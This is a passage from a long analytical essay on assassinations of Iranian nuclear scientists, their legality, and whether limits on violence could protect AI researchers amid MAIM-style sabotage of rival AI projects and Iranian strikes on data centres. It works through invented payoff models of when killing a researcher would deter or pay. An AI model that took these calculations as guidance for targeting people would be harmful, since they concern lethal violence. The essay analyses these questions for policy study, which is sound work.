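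The age of the Iranian victims supports both sides. The eleven were 60 years old on average, so they had decades of experience. But ten had held university posts, and at least some had spent years training their successors. A reporter on the Frontline investigation said Iran had apparently pushed hard for at least the past decade to educate people in nuclear work.

Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, told the programme that the killings had "zero impact". His answer is weak evidence, because he also denies that Iran wants a bomb and could hardly admit to losing the people who would build one. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five scientists, was more candid, saying that the loss had created a gap that would take time to fill, though he insisted it could be filled.

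Later events suggest that Iran had begun to fill the gap left by the killings. In March 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post, the Israeli military said Iran had been rebuilding parts of its weapons work since the previous June. Israel bombed a partly underground site where it said nuclear scientists were developing key components of a weapon. If that was true, Iran had found people to continue the work within nine months. But Israel was justifying a new war at the time and had reason to exaggerate. The Frontline team saw no large-scale reconstruction at Iran's main nuclear sites.

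Nobody can separate the effect of the killings from that of the bombing of laboratories and enrichment plants in the same days. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reports that early intelligence assessments suggested the whole campaign, killings and bombing together, might have set Iran back only months. Israeli, American and UN officials later told The Washington Post that the campaign had probably set Iran back years.

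The effect of the killings of 2010 to 2012 is easier to judge because no bombing campaign accompanied them, though sanctions and sabotage did. The killings did not stop Iran from enriching uranium, and by May 2025 it had about 400 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Iran never built a bomb, but the killings may not be the reason. Its leaders may have chosen not to build one, since they had ordered the weapons project scaled down in 2003, years before the first of these deaths.

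Fear is even harder to measure. Some Iranian scientists must have turned down weapons work after colleagues were killed, but they had good reason to keep it quiet. Public anger is easier to see: thousands attended funerals for those killed in June 2025, and a preacher told a crowd in Tehran that the nation would continue down "this glorious path". The supreme leader had handpicked the preachers there, so the sermon shows what the government wanted people to feel. Georgia Tech's Jordan and Whitlark think killing scientists may delay a programme but is unlikely to end it, and could make a government want the bomb more.

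Killing scientists can also make nuclear inspections harder. Less than a year after the attempt on his life, Abbasi, by then Iran's nuclear chief, addressed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. He complained that documents related to international sanctions had listed the dead men's names and addresses, and told the agency to "clear its name". Tobey warned at the time that such killings would give Iran a reason to hide its scientists from inspectors. Iran has barred inspectors from its key sites since June 2025, but it would probably have done so after the bombing even if no scientists had been killed.

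On this evidence, killing scientists can probably delay a programme, mainly when an attacker strikes many at once and also destroys their records and equipment. There is no good example of a programme ending because of killings alone. Whitlark counted 48 killings in a talk described in the Notre Dame International Security Center's *Targeting the Talent*, and remarked that this isn't many if the strategy works. The low number is weaker evidence against the strategy than it seems, since few states have been both desperate enough to try it and able to reach the scientists.

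### What the law says

In peacetime, human rights law forbids states to kill people arbitrarily, and designing weapons for one's own government does not remove that protection. The killings in Germany, Brussels and Paris were therefore murders, whoever ordered them. The Iranian cases before 2025 are almost as clear, unless Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict governed by the laws of war. The Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025) examines whether such a conflict existed even before the strikes of 13 June. There is no doubt that the 2026 war was an armed conflict, as Just Security explains.

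In war, an army may attack enemy soldiers at any time, including soldiers who do research. It may attack a civilian only while that person is taking a direct part in hostilities. Lawyers disagree about whether designing a weapon counts as direct participation.

In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed three tests, all of which an act must pass. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly. And it must be designed to help one side in the conflict at the other's expense. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at the US Military Academy, took part in the expert meetings behind these tests and applies them to Iran in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). He thinks that knowingly working on a nuclear weapon passes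 the first and third.

Lawyers disagree about the second test. For the ICRC, an act causes harm directly only if it does so in one step, and a bomb designer is several steps away, because other people must build the weapon, decide to use it and deliver it. Its guidance therefore treats research and weapons design as indirect participation, like work in a munitions factory. But according to a footnote, some experts doubted whether this could hold in extreme cases, such as that of the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War.

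American government lawyers have taken a harsher view. In a 1989 memorandum on the assassination ban, W. Hays Parks suggested asking whether a man's civilian job contributed more to the war than his service as a soldier would. His prime example of someone an enemy might lawfully attack was a key scientist in a vital weapons programme. By that standard, the Germans could lawfully have killed Oppenheimer. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* reports that the United States calls such people "quasi-combatants".

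Schmitt proposes asking how indispensable a person's work is to the use of force. He leaned towards thinking the June 2025 killings were lawful, but said he did not have enough facts and expected scholars he respects to disagree. Much depends on how close Iran was to a weapon. *JUSTICE* published an argument that the SPND scientists were working "with the specific purpose of deploying nuclear weapons against Israel". But Mekhennet and colleagues report that neither the CIA nor the Mossad believed Iran had started to build a bomb. If the agencies were right, the scientists were preparing for a decision that Iran's leaders had not made, and the case that they were directly participating in hostilities is much weaker.

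Even when a scientist is a lawful target, the attacker must take precautions to protect his civilian neighbours and must not cause civilian deaths that are excessive compared with the military advantage. The strikes on apartment blocks are hard to defend by that standard, especially if the scientist's death would delay the programme only briefly.

### Why scientists had less protection than spies

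The cases differ in how easily the victims' state could have retaliated in kind and in how hard the attacker thought the victims would be to replace.

| Possible targets | Could their state have answered in kind? | Did the rival think them hard to replace? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Soviet bomb scientists, Cold War | Yes | Probably less and less after 1949 | No proven killing |
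| Werner Heisenberg, 1944 | Hardly; American bomb scientists were far away and under guard | Yes | Berg did not shoot |
| German engineers in Egypt, 1962–63 | Egypt with difficulty; West Germany was unlikely to try | Yes, Egypt had hired them from abroad | One probable killing, other attacks |
| Gerald Bull, 1990 | Canada was unlikely to try | Probably | Shot dead; killer unknown |
| Iranian scientists, 2010–20 | With difficulty | Some of them | At least five deaths |
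| Iranian scientists, 2025–26 | Iran had missiles but could rarely reach a chosen person | Yes, Israel selected them for this | At least eleven deaths in 2025, more in 2026 |

This roughly matches the repeated game's prediction, because the attackers saw a large gain and had little to fear from retaliation in kind. The table cannot show which factor mattered more, since the two nearly always occurred together. The attackers also had fewer mild alternatives than a government that catches a spy. Israel could not expel a physicist from Tehran the way Washington could expel a KGB officer within days.

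Before 2025, Israel killed Iranian scientists in ways it could deny, which Tobey thought lowered the risk of a severe response. Israel no longer seems to think it needs that secrecy. By June 2025 it had badly weakened Iran's allies and air defences, and it claimed responsibility for that month's killings within a day.

Iran has been able to hit back only crudely. In 2011 its ambassador to the IAEA said Iran was "not going to retaliate", which Tobey read partly as a reminder that it could. Iranian missiles damaged laboratories at Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science in June 2025. Press TV's *Israel’s Rafael Arms Industries engineer injured in Iranian missile strike dies* (2026) reported that an engineer from the arms company Rafael died of wounds from a strike in April 2026, but nothing in the public record shows that Iran was aiming at him. Long before either war, the Israeli scholar Avner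 Cohen asked what would happen if the Iranians started killing scientists too.

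## Sabotage of rival AI projects

The campaign against Iran's nuclear programme hit both scientists and equipment. A government that feared a rival's AI project might attack only the equipment, since the most advanced AI systems depend on enormous data centres full of specialised chips.

The Cold War restraint gives little direct reason to expect governments to hold back from sabotaging rival AI projects. Jack Devine's list of forbidden acts includes counterfeiting currency but not damaging equipment, and Haviland Smith spoke only of violence between operatives. By 1964 the KGB's Thirteenth Department was putting more effort into sabotage than into killing.

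The most likely reasons for the restraint don't apply well to AI projects. Killing a replaceable officer gained the KGB little, but a state that expected a rival's AI to overpower it would gain a great deal by stopping the project. It also couldn't expel a data center as it could an intelligence officer. Fear of retaliation applies better, because the United States and China each have data centers that the other could attack.

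### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for managing such attacks comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the AI company Scale AI at the time. They argue that states will threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutually assured destruction of the nuclear age.

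Their argument begins with what a government would fear if a rival came close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the rival kept control of it, it could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and perhaps escape nuclear deterrence. If the rival lost control, the AI itself could threaten other countries' survival. A government that believed this would want to stop the project even if it trusted the rival's intentions.

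The paper describes a ladder of increasingly severe actions. It does not propose killing anyone, but people could come to harm on every rung.

| Rung | What the state does | How it could affect people |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learns about the rival's project | Employees who pass on secrets risk prison or worse |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoils the project's work | Saboteurs may include "extorted insiders" |
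| Open cyberattack | Visibly disrupts a data center or its power | Others may depend on the same services |
| Physical attack | Damages or destroys data centers | Staff, guards and neighbours may die |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | Soldiers and civilians may die, as in any war |

Most of the last column is inference, but the extortion of insiders comes from the paper. Extortion means threatening someone, so coercion of individuals appears on the second rung of the ladder, well before missile strikes.

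Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat could be stabilising because a government that expects rivals to wreck its project has less reason to race ahead. If the rivals started with mild sabotage, the government would have a chance to back down. The threat could also persuade it to accept inspections, so that its rivals would not have to rely on espionage alone to learn what it was building. Hendrycks and colleagues also favour putting data centers in remote places to limit deaths if an attack came.

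*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) distinguishes MAIM from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would disable a dangerous project before anyone could use it. The paper compares this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That precedent weakens the hope that sabotage would spare people, since Israel was killing scientists who worked on the same programme.

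Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney puts the chance that such attacks or threats will slow American AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent. The figure is the product of three estimates: a 70 percent chance that China expects a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it then attacks, and a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. Delaney treats the three as largely independent, but they may not be, since China would be more willing to attack if it expected the United States to back down.

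Delaney also lists the actions China might take, from mildest to most severe, and places "frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers" above deniable sabotage of data centers but below conventional missile strikes on them. The list draws partly on the MAIM paper, whose own escalation ladder does not include assassination. Delaney does not recommend assassination and thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

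### The "threat of sabotage" regime

Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a similar situation with much less enthusiasm in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Both are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that fears advanced AI could cause human extinction. They call the situation "Threat of Sabotage", one of four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Countries would keep their AI systems weak because each expected the others to interfere with anything stronger.

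Whether this lasted would depend on "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI. If a breakout takes six months and rivals need nine to notice and respond, the threat of sabotage is useless. Countries could help rivals notice sooner by letting them monitor AI projects, as the Treaty on Open Skies let countries fly reconnaissance flights over each other's territory. They could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centers, as the naval powers scrapped warships under a 1922 treaty.

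Security would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing an AI system, yet poor enough for a rival government to spy on the project and sabotage it. It is hard to see how a company could aim for that level. Sabotage might also stop working as each side learned to defend against methods the other had already used.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high, the same rating they give a race for dominance led by the American government. They prefer an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development, and see mutual sabotage as at best a step toward one.

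### Red lines and hidden projects

It is easier to tell whether a CIA officer has been killed than whether an AI project has become dangerous, because the danger grows gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis replies that AI already speeds up AI research and will do so more with each model, so a developer could gradually approach the line without clearly crossing it. He also thinks a recursion might move too fast for a rival to notice and respond.

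Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. Governments could clarify their limits in talks, and if talks failed, they could use mild sabotage to signal that the other side had gone too far.

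The last point is weaker than it looks, because a developer whose training run goes badly may blame its own engineers and learn nothing from the sabotage.

Hidden projects are a further difficulty. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily, and that protecting them would take much time and effort and make a developer less competitive. This is a good answer as long as dangerous AI needs huge facilities, but that may change. A commenter on Delaney's review pointed out that if training became three times as efficient each year, a run costing $1 billion would cost about $4 million five years later.

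Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, yet under MAIM the threat is supposed to get other states to accept inspections. He would rather limit things that are easier to see, such as chip factories and large concentrations of chips, and do so long before anyone approached superintelligence. That would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least waiting longer for them.

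### Whether delay is enough

Sabotage may slow a project without stopping it. Developers keep earlier versions of a model and can restore one from before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. Abecassis has taken part in exercises in which players acted out an AI race between the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other, but he had not seen sabotage halt AI development.

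A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose success would be worth V to the state running a project, which costs C, and rivals stop it with probability s. On average the state gains by going ahead if

(1 − s) × V > C

If V = 100 and C = 10, rivals must be able to stop the project more than 90 percent of the time to deter it. If they can stop it only half the time, going ahead is still worth 40 on average, so they would have to threaten additional harm worth more than 40. These numbers are invented, and a cautious government might give up even when the average payoff is positive. But V could be enormous for superintelligence, so even quite effective sabotage might not deter anyone.

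Abecassis expects that states needing to do further harm would move towards the top of the escalation ladder and threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage is useful even against a determined rival, because the rival must spend money on protection instead of research. They also doubt that any state expecting such resistance would press on whatever the consequences. Neither side can point to a real case in which a government had to choose.

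### Attribution and escalation

Retaliating for an attack on an AI project depends on knowing whom to blame. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the American research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, discusses how to prevent such attacks. In one chapter, Karl Mueller considers making attacks less likely to succeed, threatening to punish them, and offering rivals reasons not to attack. The editors warn in their introduction that threats of punishment would be hard to rely on, because cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could all remain covert.

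Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a developer that expects its project to be wrecked has a reason to stop no matter who would do it. This is right about the decision to build superintelligence, but it doesn't help keep sabotage limited. If a saboteur killed an engineer and nobody could tell which country had sent him, no government would face consequences for going beyond damage to machines.

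Uncertainty could also lead to retaliation against the wrong country, especially if the two sides had no private channel like the one Colby used after Welch's murder. A fire at a data center could have many causes, and Russia, which Delaney thinks has less hope of competing in AI, might have more reason than China to start one.

RAND's critics of MAIM worry most about escalation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a warning he made earlier with two colleagues about "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and may start a war by mistake. He thinks that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Delaney adds that the United States might not be able to tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a nuclear warhead.

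Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They argue that an agreed escalation ladder would at least make a sudden leap to war less likely. They have a point, since a frightened government does not need a theory to attack. But they also want sabotage in self-defence to become more acceptable under international norms, and governments that accept it for the gravest threats may find it easier to use against lesser ones.

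Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite rule. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and each would protect its society and data centers well enough to survive an attack. He admits that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, as he believes it will. If one country could suddenly pull far ahead, a promise not to interfere would matter most but also be hardest to keep.

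### Iran's attacks on data centers

On 1 March 2026, the day after American and Israeli forces began striking Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services. Another drone landed near a third data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon confirmed this, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

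*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that outages at the data centers affected banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War* quoted a statement from Amazon that it was "prioritising the safety of our personnel".

Iranian state media said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported the American military, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). The American military did use Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's AI model Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The military did not disclose whether the strikes had disrupted its work. News reports described another strike on Amazon in Bahrain around 1 April, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies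 including Microsoft and Google. Amazon had not confirmed that strike when Verdict published *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*.

A ceasefire in April stopped the fighting, but the threats continued. In October Iranian state television interviewed Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, under a headline threatening American data centers and AI sites across the region if anyone attacked Iran again (Press TV, *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets*, 2026). On 30 November news media reported that he had made a similar threat to CNN, this time about data centers that American companies were building in the region for AI. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026). He predicted that attacking them would cause a crisis worse than that of 1929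 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*).

The prediction is hard to believe because damage to three working data centers in March caused outages rather than a crash. The threat is more credible, since Iran has already carried out such attacks.

Neither the attacks nor the threats were MAIM in practice. Iran gave no sign of trying to stop an American superintelligence, and the sites it hit served ordinary businesses as well as the military. Rezaei threatened the data centers to deter air strikes, not to slow progress in AI. Iran also has far less AI infrastructure to lose, so a threat to retaliate in kind would do little to deter it.

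The strikes show that a government at war will treat a commercial data center as a target, but they reveal much less about what the United States and China would do in peacetime. Neither country is publicly known to have physically attacked the other's data centers.

### Equipment and people

A limit that allowed attacks on machines but not on people would have the important advantage of being fairly easy to recognise, like the limit on killing officers. Two governments might argue for years about which AI projects are too dangerous, but both would know that shooting a researcher broke the limit.

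Accepting some sabotage might make the limit on killing easier to keep. Like expulsion in the Cold War, disabling a data center could give a frightened government a response short of murder. The reader who commented on Delaney's review similarly argued that officials under pressure to retaliate could step up their cyberattacks instead of calling for war. The distinction between sabotage and killing would be more realistic if data centers were remote and had few staff, or if attacks damaged software rather than buildings.

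The opposite argument is that an attack on a data center could kill people. A data center has technicians and guards, and one under construction may have many more workers. Bombing it at night may kill fewer of them, but the attacker can't be sure that nobody will die. If people did die, the targeted state might not care that the attacker had been aiming at the chips. It might retaliate by killing someone on purpose, and each side could then claim that the other had broken the restraint first.

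When sabotage fails, a state may be tempted to target people instead. If a company can restore its model from a copy and move the work elsewhere, its leading researchers may start to look like the hardest part of the project to replace. Better protection for data centers, which Mazarr recommends for good reasons, could increase the temptation by leaving researchers as the easier target. Delaney's list suggests a further temptation, because killing a few researchers in secret may seem less dangerous than firing missiles. If it does, a government that agreed not to kill researchers would have to skip the step that seems milder and either stop or go on to missile strikes.

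Iran's experience largely supports the pessimists. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges in roughly the same years that assassins killed Iranian scientists, so the chance to sabotage equipment clearly did not protect people. But the United States, which Barnett and Scher name with Israel as responsible for cyberattacks on the programme, denied any part in the killings, and no evidence has shown otherwise. One state can apparently attack only machines while its partner also kills scientists, so the first state's restraint does not keep the scientists safe.

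A government would have little to gain from killing the people who work on a dangerous AI project if damaging their equipment reliably stopped it. But if the damage only delayed the project by a few months, the temptation to kill them would grow each time sabotage failed.

Neither MAIM nor the "threat of sabotage" regime contains an explicit promise to leave researchers alone. Barnett and Scher come closest when they ask how a country could show that it would strike only data centers and not "human population centers". Such an assurance would be valuable to a city, but they were not considering the murder of a single engineer.

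## Whether a limit on violence could protect AI researchers

Nobody has shown that any state has killed or abducted a foreign researcher for their work on AI. But at least one AI researcher has died in another state's missile attack, and the deaths of several others have led to rumours of murder.

Majid Tajan Jari taught and researched AI in Iran. According to an Instagram post by maedetech (2025), archived by the monitoring group Airwars, he died in June 2025 of injuries from a missile attack on a civilian area of Tehran. He is probably the AI expert whom the Institute for Science and International Security listed among that month's dead. That expert may have died only because of an explosion in a neighbouring building. Israel was targeting nuclear scientists, and no known evidence suggests it was aiming at Tajan Jari.

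Ali Ehsanian, an Iranian data scientist who had once worked for the defence ministry, died in Nice in March 2026, while Iran was at war with Israel and the United States. In June the Iranian outlet Press TV said that all the evidence pointed to the Mossad. Israel Hayom (2026) reported that French police said the case was unsolved and did not rule out murder. Ben Ari (2026) reported in *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'* that the circumstances had still not been made public. Israel was killing Iranian scientists the month he died, so the accusation isn't absurd. But Press TV speaks for a government that was fighting Israel, so its claim is not enough to establish that he was murdered.

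Similar suspicions surround some deaths in China. The Week's *Death of five top Chinese AI scientists in recent years raises concerns* (2025) covers the death of Sun Jian, chief scientist of the image-recognition company Megvii, from a sudden illness at 45. Feng Yanghe, a 38-year-old professor at China's National University of Defence Technology, died in a car crash in Beijing in July 2023. NDTV cites reports of at least nine deaths among Chinese scientists in sensitive fields, most attributed to accidents or illness or left unexplained. The Star's *Early deaths of top Chinese AI scientists raise concerns about industry pressures* (2025) discusses stress at work rather than foreign killers.

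Early deaths are fairly common among Chinese researchers in general. Times Higher Education's *‘Worrying pattern’ of early deaths among Chinese scientists* (2025) cites a database that recorded at least 76 who died before the age of 60 in roughly the first eleven months of 2025. In 2026, Americans became alarmed about ten or eleven "missing scientists", some of whom were not scientists. The science writer Mick West pointed out that more than 700,000 people hold top-secret posts in American aerospace and nuclear work. About 250 of them would ordinarily have died by murder or suicide in the same years, so anyone searching for suspicious deaths in a group that large will find some.

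### Why the United States and China might hold back

AI researchers on both sides are easy to find because they sign their papers, speak at conferences and change employers publicly. A government that began killing a rival's researchers would therefore expose its own to retaliation. Even a few deaths could lead talented researchers who fear for their families to move to another field or country. Neither government could be sure of gaining more than it lost, although Ward Thomas's point about open societies suggests that Americans might be easier targets.

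As far as Western governments and companies have described them, Chinese operations against foreign AI specialists have aimed to obtain what those people know. Hackers whom the security company Proofpoint links to China have targeted American and Japanese think tanks, firms and universities since 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). They posed as a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal the logins of AI policy experts, according to Stan's *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (2026).

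Other methods take longer. IBTimes UK's *MI5 Warns 100+ UK Academics Were Linked to China-Funded AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned universities about research funded by an institute that MI5 says has links to Chinese intelligence. The US Department of Justice accused a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. The department also described Chinese talent programmes that reward people for passing on research they have done abroad.

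Viktor Cherkashin spent months working on a CIA officer in Lebanon, whom the KGB needed alive. A foreign service has a similar reason not to kill an AI researcher who may one day answer an email, accept a grant or change jobs, because it would lose any chance to use that researcher.

But theft mainly suits a state trying to catch up. A state that expects a rival to overtake it, or fears what the rival's AI could do, wants to slow the rival down, and stealing secrets doesn't do that. China's current methods are therefore weaker evidence of how either government would behave if it thought the other was about to win.

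China also kept the CIA officers John Downey and Richard Fecteau alive, although no agreement required this and it could have shot them without anyone finding out. If Washington and Beijing did want an agreement, a ban on harming people would be short and easy to explain, and they wouldn't first have to settle which AI projects were dangerous.

### Why the comparison may fail

Unlike most CIA officers in Cold War Moscow, a researcher at an AI company has no diplomatic immunity. This would matter most on a trip abroad, where a government could arrest the researcher and hold them for years. At home, the researcher has only the same police protection as everyone else.

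Retaliation is more complicated when the victim works for a private company. After gunmen killed Richard Welch in Athens, William Colby could send his own officers to confront the KGB within weeks. A company whose researcher was killed would have to ask its government to act. The government might hesitate to treat the death as an attack on the state, particularly if it was on bad terms with the company or wanted a trade deal with the suspected country.

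Washington could expel diplomats to punish a killing, but it has no similarly mild way to remove a Chinese researcher from a laboratory in Beijing. The nearest equivalent is to offer a better job, as West Germany did to draw its engineers home from Egypt. But many researchers will not move to a rival country at any salary, and their own government may not let them leave.

Other states might not hold back even if the United States and China did. In November 2026 American prosecutors announced charges against Igor D'iu, a Russian accused of spying on and stalking employees of a California technology company. *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) identifies the company as Palantir, which makes software for armies and governments. The charges don't accuse D'iu of planning to kill anyone, and no court has decided whether they are true. But the American prosecutor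 in charge called the case "a state-sponsored operation to target and harass" the company's staff (Miller, 2026, *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*). D'iu told investigators that his handlers chose the company because it was helping Ukraine.

Russia's alleged motive was unrelated to a race to build the best AI. A promise between Washington and Beijing would not have covered the operation. China could keep its promise and might even benefit if the United States lost researchers to Russian violence.

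A limit on violence would probably protect AI researchers even less in open war. In April 2026, American-Israeli strikes hit Sharif University of Technology in Tehran and damaged what Iranian authorities called an AI center, according to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran's progress, AI learning*. The head of the university thought the attackers were targeting symbols of national progress, though they may have had another reason. Either way, working at a university evidently gives AI researchers little protection once bombing has started.

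The most serious objection is that a state could gain more from killing AI researchers. Killing an ordinary CIA officer brought the KGB little, but a government that thought the first country to build superintelligence would dominate all the others might highly value even a short delay to a rival's work.

### How much one researcher matters

The repeated game used earlier for the CIA and the KGB gives a rough idea of when retaliation would be enough. With the same figures as before (L = 4 and d = 0.9), the future loss from mutual killing is 36, so a state does better to hold back if

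g < q × 36

Here g is the gain from one killing and q is the chance that the victim's side identifies the killer and responds.

To connect this with AI, suppose that delaying a rival by one month is worth 10.

| Delay caused by one death | Gain | Chance of attribution needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| About six days | 2 | About 6 percent |
| One month | 10 | About 28 percent |
| Three months | 30 | About 83 percent |
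| Ten months | 100 | Even certainty is not enough |

A state should hold back from killing a researcher if the death would delay its rival by less than a week, even if it thinks it has a 90% chance of getting away with the killing. But no threat of this size can deter the state if the death would delay the rival by most of a year. These numbers are invented, and another government might value a month's delay far more highly. They still show that the disagreement is mainly about how much one researcher matters.

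A race can also weaken the threat of retaliation. The figure of 36 assumes that mutual killing continues indefinitely. If a government expects to win within three years and then be safe from retaliation, only three years of losses count, and the total falls to about 9.8. A one-month delay would then be worth a killing even if the rival was certain to identify the killer. A gain of 2 would still be too small if the chance of attribution was above about 20 percent.

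Researchers look more important if AI improves mainly through better methods rather than more computing power, since people have to think of the methods. Sabotaging data centers would also be less useful in that case, because a developer with better methods can do more with the ones it has left.

However, better methods need not depend on a few people, since they could come from hundreds of small discoveries by different teams as easily as from one brilliant idea. Researchers also need computing power to test which methods work. If a researcher is killed, the company still has its computers, its code and the records of past experiments. The Manhattan Project depended much more on what Robert Oppenheimer and a few others carried in their heads.

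AI now does a growing share of the research itself. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September 2026 at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares, according to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute to the prime minister, reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). This doesn't show that the agents produced twice as much, since an agent may run up a large bill on an idea that a good researcher would have dropped early. Still, a company can run more copies of an agent within minutes, which it can't do with a person.

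Automation could make a few people more important for a while. If one researcher directs a thousand agents, losing that researcher might hold up more work than losing a programmer did in 2020. But the agents' instructions and results form a record, which the physicists of 1943 did not have, and a colleague who can read it could probably take over in days or weeks.

How much an attacker could gain also depends on the number of qualified people. When the "missing scientists" theory reached Congress, Representative James Walkinshaw replied that the United States had thousands of nuclear experts, and that an adversary could not do much to its programme by targeting ten of them. The leading AI companies employ fewer people who can direct the training of a frontier model, but several companies in each country are working on much the same problems, so an attacker would have to slow all of them.

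A state that feared losing control of AI would have another reason to leave researchers alone. According to the British institute's letter, there are "no known methods" for ensuring that an AI model consistently does what its developers intend. If a rival is building something dangerous, the people who test and monitor it are among the last anyone should want to remove.

These arguments suggest that killing one researcher would usually gain a state little. The exceptions would be killing one of a few leaders at a particular moment, or attacking many people at once, as in Iran. But a government acts on its own estimate of a researcher's importance, and American officials in 1944 badly overestimated Werner Heisenberg's. They could at least check by sending Moe Berg to hear him lecture. Fame is a poor guide to who is hard to replace, but it may be all that a foreign service can learn about an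 AI company's researchers from outside.

### Attacks by people with no government behind them

In early April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Prosecutors charged a man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Police said they had found a manifesto in which he urged people to kill AI executives and investors. Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026) describes this case and others from the same months. On 15 April a man delivered an envelope to Anthropic's headquarters and said one of its executives was in danger of being killed. San Francisco police also responded several times to threats against staff at AI companies.

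Liferaft, a company that monitors the internet for threats, reported that threats against AI executives and data centers had risen sevenfold between late February and May. It sells protection against such threats, so its figure may be too high, but the police reports also suggest an increase. Il Post attributes the hostility mainly to fears about jobs, the environment and social stability. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a foreign state was involved.

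Private attacks on AI staff make it harder to tell when a state is responsible for one. Suppose investigators find a clue, such as an unexplained payment from abroad, that is ten times as likely in a foreign state's attack as in a private one. If foreign states carry out half of all attacks, the clue raises the chance that a state was responsible to about 91 percent. If they carry out only one in twenty, it raises the chance to about 34 percent. Few presidents would retaliate on those odds, so each additional private attack lowers q for any state that wants its own attack to pass as private.

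The two kinds of threat can look alike at first. According to Il Post, some people applied for jobs at AI companies, possibly under false names, and then threatened the staff. Anthropic has told investors that it expects spies and others to seek work there "under false identities", so an employer can't tell from a false name whether an applicant is angry, foreign, or both. The Palantir case began similarly. When police asked D'iu why he had followed one of the company's employees in his car, he said he had wanted to ask her on a date.

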